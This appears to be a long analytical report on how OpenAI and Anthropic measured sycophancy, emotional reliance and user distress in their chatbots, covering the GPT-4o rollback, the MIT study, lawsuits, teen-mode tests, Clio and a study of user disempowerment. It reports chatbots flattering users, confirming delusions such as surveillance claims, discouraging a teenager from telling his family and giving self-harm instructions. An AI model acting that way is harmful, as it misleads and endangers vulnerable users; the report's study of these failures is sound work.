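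OpenAI took about six months to add emotional harm to its standard review before release. In May 2025, it admitted that research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process. In October, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, it published new baseline safety evaluations. In the GPT-5.1 card the following month, OpenAI confirmed that the standard review now covered emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

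### Whether bad behaviour now blocks a release

OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was an imperfect measure or testers' judgement and A/B results looked good. This reform directly addresses the decision to overrule testers' concerns, but it is hard to verify because OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the updates it decided not to release.

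For the August 2026 update, OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with the company's safety policies. On self-harm, compliance fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of messages breaking the policies tripled. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression. It released the model anyway, and said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during experiments with real users.

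This case differs from April 2025. The online experiments looked for harmful answers instead of measuring user satisfaction, and the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, so the 9.9% figure does not estimate ordinary use. The new model also did better than the May 2026 version, which scored 0.852. Still, the company again had a worrying result from one test and a reassuring result from a trial on users, and it again relied on the trial. The card gives no sample size for the online experiments, so readers cannot judge how large an increase in harmful answers the experiments could have missed.

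OpenAI promised to investigate why its offline and online results differed. It had made the same promise for GPT-5.3 Instant in March and in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. It released all three models with the difference apparently still unexplained.

For some other kinds of behaviour, OpenAI requires a model to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use it internally, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company introduced these evaluations as it tightened its controls on a model with dangerous hacking ability, so they are not evidence that an unpleasant or flattering personality would stop a ChatGPT update.

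### The other promises

The remaining commitments have had mixed results:

- Opt-in "alpha" testing by interested users. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That is wider testing, but by chosen partners and not by ordinary users who volunteer.
- More weight for expert trials. Nothing public shows how OpenAI now weighs them. In a release note of March 2026 the company did acknowledge that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".
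- Better offline evaluations. OpenAI now also tests new models on samples of real conversations, including for deception. It warns that the resulting estimates are sometimes significantly biased.
- A choice of personalities. ChatGPT users can now pick styles such as "candid" or "friendly". This was probably the easiest promise to keep, and it won't protect a user who would choose to be flattered.
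- More weight for long-term satisfaction. OpenAI has published no measure of it. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.
- Fuller announcements, with known limitations even for small updates. In June 2025 OpenAI listed the faults of a voice update, including rare unintended sounds that resembled advertisements. Its notes on updates to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026 describe changes of style in a few sentences and list no known limitations.

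OpenAI's announcements have improved in one respect. When it introduced an update in August 2024, it said it could not yet describe exactly how the model's responses differed. In March 2026 it told users that it was reducing teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe", which gave them a specific change to look for.

### What the quick rollback could not undo

OpenAI responded quickly. It changed the system prompt within three days of completing the rollout and had replaced the model by the fifth day after the rollout began. At Microsoft, by comparison, three months passed between the complaints from India and the trouble with Bing in the United States. OpenAI could also replace GPT-4o for everyone at once because it hosts the model. A developer can't do that once people have downloaded a model. OpenAI's account of the failure was frank enough that Willison compared it to a good report on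 a technical outage.

There is some evidence that detection improved afterwards. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. This time the first warning did not depend on public complaints from users. However, a monitor that counts flagged content may not detect flattery, since a sycophantic answer can be polite.

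The argument from speed holds for HH but is much weaker for sycophancy in general. Users noticed HH because it was absurd. GG was milder, and OpenAI's release notes record no new version of GPT-4o between the rollback and the arrival of GPT-5 on 7 August. GG was therefore the default for about four weeks before HH and another 100 days after it, or roughly 128 days in total, compared with at most five for HH. Even if HH did ten times as much harm per day, GG would have done more than twice as much in total. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt after the rollback, which may have reduced the difference, but OpenAI itself says that prompts have limited effect. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

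Withdrawing a model also does not help people who have already acted on its answers. During the episode, Fortune carried a warning that users might make serious life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The Times reporters found that some people were caught up in conversations with ChatGPT for hours and others for weeks or months. They identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with it. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. Some of the cases later led to lawsuits.

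Those figures cannot be attributed to the April update, because the reporters do not divide the cases by version. A list of known cases also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot. The list does show that serious cases continued through the spring and summer, after OpenAI had told users that the problem version was gone.

OpenAI could not have said how many people were affected. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress.

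## Measuring distress among ChatGPT users, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, six months after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress in a given week. Some of its staff had worried since 2020 about users in distress.

### Replika and the voice mode

At that time the public used OpenAI's models mainly through other companies' products, such as Replika, an app for creating artificial friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their Replika companions. After the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked.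 The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

That rule covered sex, but the forum posts were about dependence, which a companion chatbot can create without any sexual content. OpenAI first studied how attached people became to its models in 2024, when it gave ChatGPT a more human voice. Outside testers of the voice mode thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how such conversations affected people.

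### The study with MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from late 2024. One examined people who already used ChatGPT. For each of more than 3 million conversations, a language model answered up to 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers also compared heavy users of the voice mode with a random sample of voice users and offered both groups a short survey, which 4,076 people completed.

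Emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group of users. On most of the questions, the answer was "yes" for fewer than 1% of most heavy users' conversations. The top tenth got "yes" answers regularly, and a few people got them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most heavy users changed little or became less emotional, but a minority became more emotional. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the change.

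The second study was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which differed in mode (text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and in the topics provided (personal, practical or none). Of the recruits, 981 finished.

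On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Those who used ChatGPT longest were lonelier and socialised less than the rest, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people who used text, but long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use.

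The trial assigned voice and topics at random, so it is strong evidence about their effects. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of time spent talking, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether the average fall in loneliness came from the chatbot or from something else that month. Of the recruits, 61% did not finish, and if people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results look better than they should.

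The four-week trial was also short for a harm that can take months to develop, and it ended before OpenAI released the flattering versions of ChatGPT in spring 2025. The study was most useful to OpenAI for showing where to look for harm, since an average over all users would mostly reflect people who ask for recipes and help with code.

### Adam Raine and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions. He died two weeks before the April update, so he never used the version that OpenAI rolled back.

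His parents sued OpenAI in August. That month, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

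The company admitted other gaps in the same post. Its classifiers, the software that decides what to block, sometimes underestimated how severe a message was. Its early safeguards had also focused on acute self-harm, so if a user said after two sleepless nights that they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat it as play and encourage them.

Short test prompts cannot show the fault in long conversations because each one starts a new conversation, without the long build-up that preceded Bing's drift in 2023. For example, a hypothetical model might answer badly 0.1% of the time when someone first mentions suicide and 5% of the time after 200 messages. A test made only of first messages would measure only the 0.1% rate, however many prompts it included.

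Testing long conversations takes a lot of work, because a person or program playing the user has to respond to each reply. By October OpenAI had built a set of difficult long conversations from realistic scenarios, and it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. It did not explain whether this was a percentage of replies or of whole conversations. If one reply in twenty is bad and the failures are independent, a conversation with 100 sensitive replies has a 99% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

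Raine's parents also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Orlins, a public defender, reports the allegation in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a sympathetic account of their complaint. In the accounts available, no court has tested it. The allegation is compatible with the employees' statement that investigators were not yet looking for self-harm, because software can score every message without anyone looking at the scores or counting the users flagged.

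### The October 2025 figures

Later that year, OpenAI measured how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress and published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below shows how many people each percentage represents, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
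|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and the total is lower than their sum. The two suicide percentages use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

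To get these numbers, OpenAI first wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed them. The company's safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations held after GPT-5's release in August 2025. OpenAI did not publish the sample's size.

OpenAI acknowledged that detection is the weak point. As with the detectors of GPT-2's text, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the real cases are this rare. If 300 of a million users (0.03%) showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else would report 270 real cases and about 400 false ones, or about 0.07% in total. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would report the same 0.07% if the true rate were 0.14%. OpenAI published neither its false-alarm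 rate nor its miss rate, and it warned that its estimates could change materially.

The 0.07% figure is for a single week, so the yearly figure depends on whether the same people show signs each week. It would also be 0.07% if they were the same people every week, but would approach 3.6% if they were different people each time. The actual figure must lie between these, and OpenAI could work it out from its records.

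Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, whereas OpenAI counted people whose messages in one week showed signs of an emergency. Both figures could be right, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI needs to protect far more people than it detected.

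### What fell by 65 to 80%

In the same post, OpenAI reported that undesirable replies had become 65% to 80% less frequent. This figure describes ChatGPT's answers, not how many users are in distress or how they fare afterwards. It compares the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October with the 15 August version, so it doesn't show how either compares with GPT-4o, the model in use during the spring.

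OpenAI estimated that the rate of bad replies fell by 65% for mental health emergencies, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. The self-harm figure includes the effect of other safeguards introduced along with the model. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so readers cannot tell how many bad replies remain.

Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o. They read more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These improvements are smaller, even though they are measured against an older model that OpenAI itself considered worse. In August, OpenAI had put GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o in mental health emergencies at more than 25%. A further 65% reduction would bring the total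 to about 74%, nearly twice the 39% the clinicians found. The clinicians' cases were harder than ordinary traffic, which may explain the gap. The clinicians may also have been stricter than OpenAI's automated graders.

Two clinicians who judged the same reply reached the same verdict in 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI did not report the share of replies judged undesirable, which is needed to tell how far this agreement exceeds chance. If half of the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71% to 77% would show real shared judgement. If only a fifth were undesirable, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance.

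The larger figures are also somewhat circular, because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to judge its replies. Any kind of harm missing from the taxonomies will also be missing from the training and the measurement.

### New tests before release

OpenAI announced that its standard tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. A harm found through use had therefore changed the review before release, which is the main purpose of an impact assessment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores, shown here as the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

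| Test | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: expressions of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI ran the two new tests on the August version only after its release. If the tests had existed earlier, reviewers would have seen that the model failed almost three-quarters of the hard cases on psychosis and mania. They might still have released it, because the addendum sets no minimum score.

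The jump from 27% to 93% is partly due to how OpenAI built the tests. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so those models were bound to score low, and almost any different model would have done better. The new model has probably improved a good deal, but the jump exaggerates the difference a typical user would notice. OpenAI itself warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

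The record for later models is uneven. The addendum warned that the tests may change, and scores from a changed test aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm in August 2026 shows that scores on distress can fall from one model to the next. But the decline came from a different and harder test, which used simulated long conversations, so it doesn't show that the gains of October 2025 have disappeared.

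Researchers outside OpenAI agreed that GPT-5 was an improvement on GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The MIT laboratory behind the earlier study also found large improvements in simulated crises, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and three competitors using teenage accounts. It credited the companies with progress on suicide prevention but found failures in handling conditions including psychosis, mania and eating disorders.

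### Teenagers in October 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a separate mode for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI switches it on when someone gives an age in that range or when its software estimates that the user is under 18. On 7 October, OpenAI released its first report on teenage use, and Common Sense Media published tests of the new mode.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenagers talked with ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. They paused or stopped within five minutes of nearly half of its reminders to take a break. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that more than 80% of teenagers with sessions over three hours had made at least one request related to learning.

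These numbers are less reassuring than they seem. An average below 15 minutes a day is possible even if 1% of teenagers spend five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spend 11 minutes, and the MIT study found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. One homework question in three hours of talk is enough to count as a learning request. The figure for break reminders needs a comparison with similar chats that had no reminder, because many people who have talked for a long time are about to stop anyway.

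The two outlets report no figure for distress, which was the subject a year earlier. In Pew Research Center's independent survey, *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had received emotional support from a chatbot.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* focuses on what happens in a crisis. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and, posing as teenagers, wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. In separate tests lasting weeks, two accounts produced four alerts. The first two, before the launch of the new mode, came three hours and three days after the first crisis message. The two after the launch came within an hour.

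The testers also sent the same 201 crisis prompts before and after the launch. Three child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that each prompt called for outside help.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any such resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
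| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts, the change from 77% to 74% could easily be due to chance, but the fall in references to crisis lines probably isn't. Because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, Common Sense Media could not tell whether the new mode caused that fall. Its clinicians judged much of the content of the later replies to be sound.

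While a tester was playing a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose between two responses. OpenAI counts such choices in the A/B tests that are part of its review process, so a choice made by someone in a psychotic episode could help determine which version is judged better.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. It told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, so most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. OpenAI added this requirement to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the report. Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and some for less. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*,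 OpenAI had also confirmed to Common Sense Media, when asked before testing, that the new features were fully launched.

The reply weakens the finding but does not refute it. Common Sense Media has not said how many accounts had been linked long enough. If only six had, six failures in a row would still rule out, at the 95% level, a chance above 39% that an alert arrives within the hour. Common Sense Media's explanation for the failures has weaker support. It infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, because only accounts with weeks of such history produced any. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the tests cannot separate the two possible causes. Testers could distinguish them by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the experiment.

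Some delay may also be deliberate. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI's head of youth and families said in August that employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that it aims to do this within an hour. The article also notes that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute at Common Sense Media that ran the tests.

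The testing also raises a doubt about OpenAI's statistics. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but in seven days it never switched any of the accounts to the teenage mode. If OpenAI's report covers only accounts it recognises as belonging to teenagers, it leaves out young people who register as adults, and they may use ChatGPT quite differently.

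### Cause, repetition and access

OpenAI's figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. As the company points out, every large population includes people in crisis, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. A share of 0.15% could mean that ChatGPT harms people, that it attracts people who are already unwell, or that it helps many of them and harms a few.

OpenAI is in a better position than anyone to find out whether a new version of ChatGPT increases distress. Its A/B tests already assign users to versions at random, so the company could compare signs of distress in the two groups as well as thumbs-up ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084% of users, it would need about 620,000 users for each version. Each group would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. Wrongly flagging some users as distressed would raise the number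 needed somewhat.

Phang and colleagues themselves raise the ethical objection that people should agree before they take part in experiments on their emotional well-being. This is a good reason not to design a version that might upset people in order to see what happens, but a weaker reason not to look for harm in a trial that the company is running anyway.

A simpler step would be to repeat the measurement. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI set no date for a second one and warned that later figures might not be comparable as its methods improve. It could avoid most of that problem by running the old method alongside the new one at least once. OpenAI has also not published an estimate for the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT was at its most flattering, so nobody can say whether the October figure of 0.07% was a rise or a fall.

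Outsiders object most strongly to their lack of access to OpenAI's data. Tom Siegel, who runs Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, said he hoped OpenAI would share data and work with outside researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Privacy is an obstacle, because these conversations are some of the most intimate records a company can hold. But the study with MIT analysed millions of conversations without anyone reading them, and OpenAI published the questions used in the analysis. Outside researchers could propose further questions for OpenAI to run and receive only the totals. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has promised three years of support to the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, but funding alone does not give the lab any records to study.

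### The lawsuits

Courts consider the question of cause one person at a time. Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn them of known dangers. The company answered in November 2025 that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company pointed to its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about suicide, and claimed that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back to the age of 11. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. Even if Raine had earlier suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT could still have made a difference, since a bad answer is most likely to hurt people who already have such thoughts.

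A California court has grouped Raine's suit with 11 others in San Francisco, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports. Five of the eight cases described in the request to group them concern deaths. Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that this suit could go ahead alongside a related one in state court. The ruling settled only whether the two suits overlap too much.

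Two later cases concern people who died after OpenAI announced its improvements. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in late 2025. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports his mother's claim that the chatbot romanticised death, and that he was using an older model. OpenAI had said in October that it was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If her account is right, either his conversations were not redirected or redirecting them did not help.

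Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody warned them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had offered parental alerts since September 2025, but only to parents who had linked their accounts, and LBCI does not report whether his parents had.

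Lawsuits against OpenAI increased quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, each sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts five private complaints in the same week. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Their claim therefore concerns what OpenAI knew and told the public, as well as what happened to individual users.

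In late 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* put it. The suits may also reveal internal measurements that OpenAI has not published, although the public may not see all of them. Raine's chat logs, which both sides rely on, are under seal.

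## Anthropic's studies of how people use Claude

OpenAI measured distress by searching conversations for signs it had already defined, but Anthropic built a tool that can also find patterns nobody thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool uses Claude to sort and summarise conversations so that staff can study them without reading them. Besides competition, the paper gives three reasons why companies had published so little about how people use their models: conversations contain private and business information, reading them can distress reviewers, and people send millions of messages a day.

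### How Clio works

1. Extract features. A program counts simple things, such as the number of turns. A Claude model summarises what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Group similar conversations. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means puts each summary in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats. There may be thousands of groups.
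3. Drop small groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, since its description might point to one person.
4. Describe the groups. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Check for leaks. A model reads every description, and Clio removes those that still contain private information.
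6. Arrange the results. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so cost is not much of an obstacle to repeating one.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic staff had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because Claude is evasive about such material. Clio is therefore weaker on the conversations that matter most for safety. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, when the summary left some out.

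An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The test used 5,000 conversations, which would yield only 50 descriptions at 100 conversations per group, the size assumed in the cost estimate. By the rule of 3/n, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions does not rule out a leak rate of 6%. The test also measured only accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might deliberately extract private information from Clio's output.

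Claude models carry out most of the steps in Clio, and Claude also wrote the test conversations. If Claude consistently misreads sarcasm, for example, the summaries will be wrong and the test may not reveal the error. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy failures could be correlated across stages, as failures were across the 27 programs. The manual checks give some protection.

### What Anthropic did with the results

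When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one case Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the conversations showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

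Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff used the results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts. The company compared Clio's results with those of its existing misuse detectors and found that the detectors had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

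These findings mostly concern people misusing Claude, and they changed enforcement and monitoring. A later study examined harm to the users themselves.

### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied Clio's methods to 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has GPS is not disempowered by being unable to navigate by the stars any more.

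The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, which distorts a value judgement. Or it might write their public comment and misstate their position, which distorts an action.

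A conversation rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each distortion, from none to severe. Severe cases include Claude confirming a delusion about a government plot, a user who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance, and a user who hands over decisions in many areas of life. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest and looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret.

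| Distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 0.5% | none found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

These figures are all shares of conversations, whereas OpenAI's figures on distress are shares of users and messages. The third column is a rough calculation that divides the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer study by 1.5 million. Distorted beliefs are the most common severe problem, but handing over decisions is the most common in the third column, which includes moderate cases.

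At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily. The risk also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which makes up about 40% of use.

Claude mostly agreed with false beliefs that users already suspected were true, and rarely invented them. In some cases it answered "CONFIRMED" to claims of surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies. These conversations tended to escalate, with each confirmation supporting a larger claim. In conversations about partners, Claude labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It also wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and later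 said "it wasn't me".

The rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that can be an easy standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare in ordinary traffic that a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level almost every time, so the difficulty of the test depends on how many severe cases it included. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

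### What users thought of these conversations

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the type of harm. Approval was well below average when a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, but still above average when a user had adopted a false belief. A user who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful for the help because, unlike one who regrets sending a message, they don't know that something went wrong.

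This finding, from another company's data, supports the explanation of how GPT-4o became sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

Anthropic doesn't train Claude on approval alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, software that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. If it scored harmful answers higher, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the number of candidates grew, but the share hardly rose or fell. Training with this model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it either.

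### A rise with several explanations

From late 2024 to late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again towards the end of the period.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise. The new models are unlikely to be the whole cause, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on release. People were also having more conversations about sensitive subjects, but that cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

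Changes in who gives feedback could by themselves produce a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are worrying and 500 are complaints about simple failures such as broken code. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, the worrying share rises from 2% to 3.3%, because only 600 rated conversations remain. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited time. The trend is therefore much weaker evidence than the December figures.

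### What a conversation cannot show

A log records what the user asked, what Claude answered and what the user said about it afterwards. It doesn't show whether the user sent a message Claude drafted, whether their life improved, or what a friend would have said instead. If Claude tells someone to leave a violent partner, the study may count that as a risk to the person's judgement, even if the advice was right.

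The study also examined each conversation separately, so someone who asks Claude one small question in each of 50 conversations a week may look independent in every one, even if they can't decide anything alone. The researchers consider the rates of actual harm a likely lower bound because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow users across conversations, and randomised trials like the one OpenAI ran with MIT. They cite two other trials of sustained AI use, which found no lasting benefit to psychological health.

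The study's proposals for Claude are training that takes long-term outcomes into account, occasional check-ins with users, and new tests for conversations with vulnerable people. It presents these as future work, not as changes Anthropic had already made. The study's rating instructions are public, so other developers could run the same measurement on their own models.

### Three faults in August 2025

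Logs are also of little use if nobody can connect them to a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, each of which made some answers worse:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
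- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
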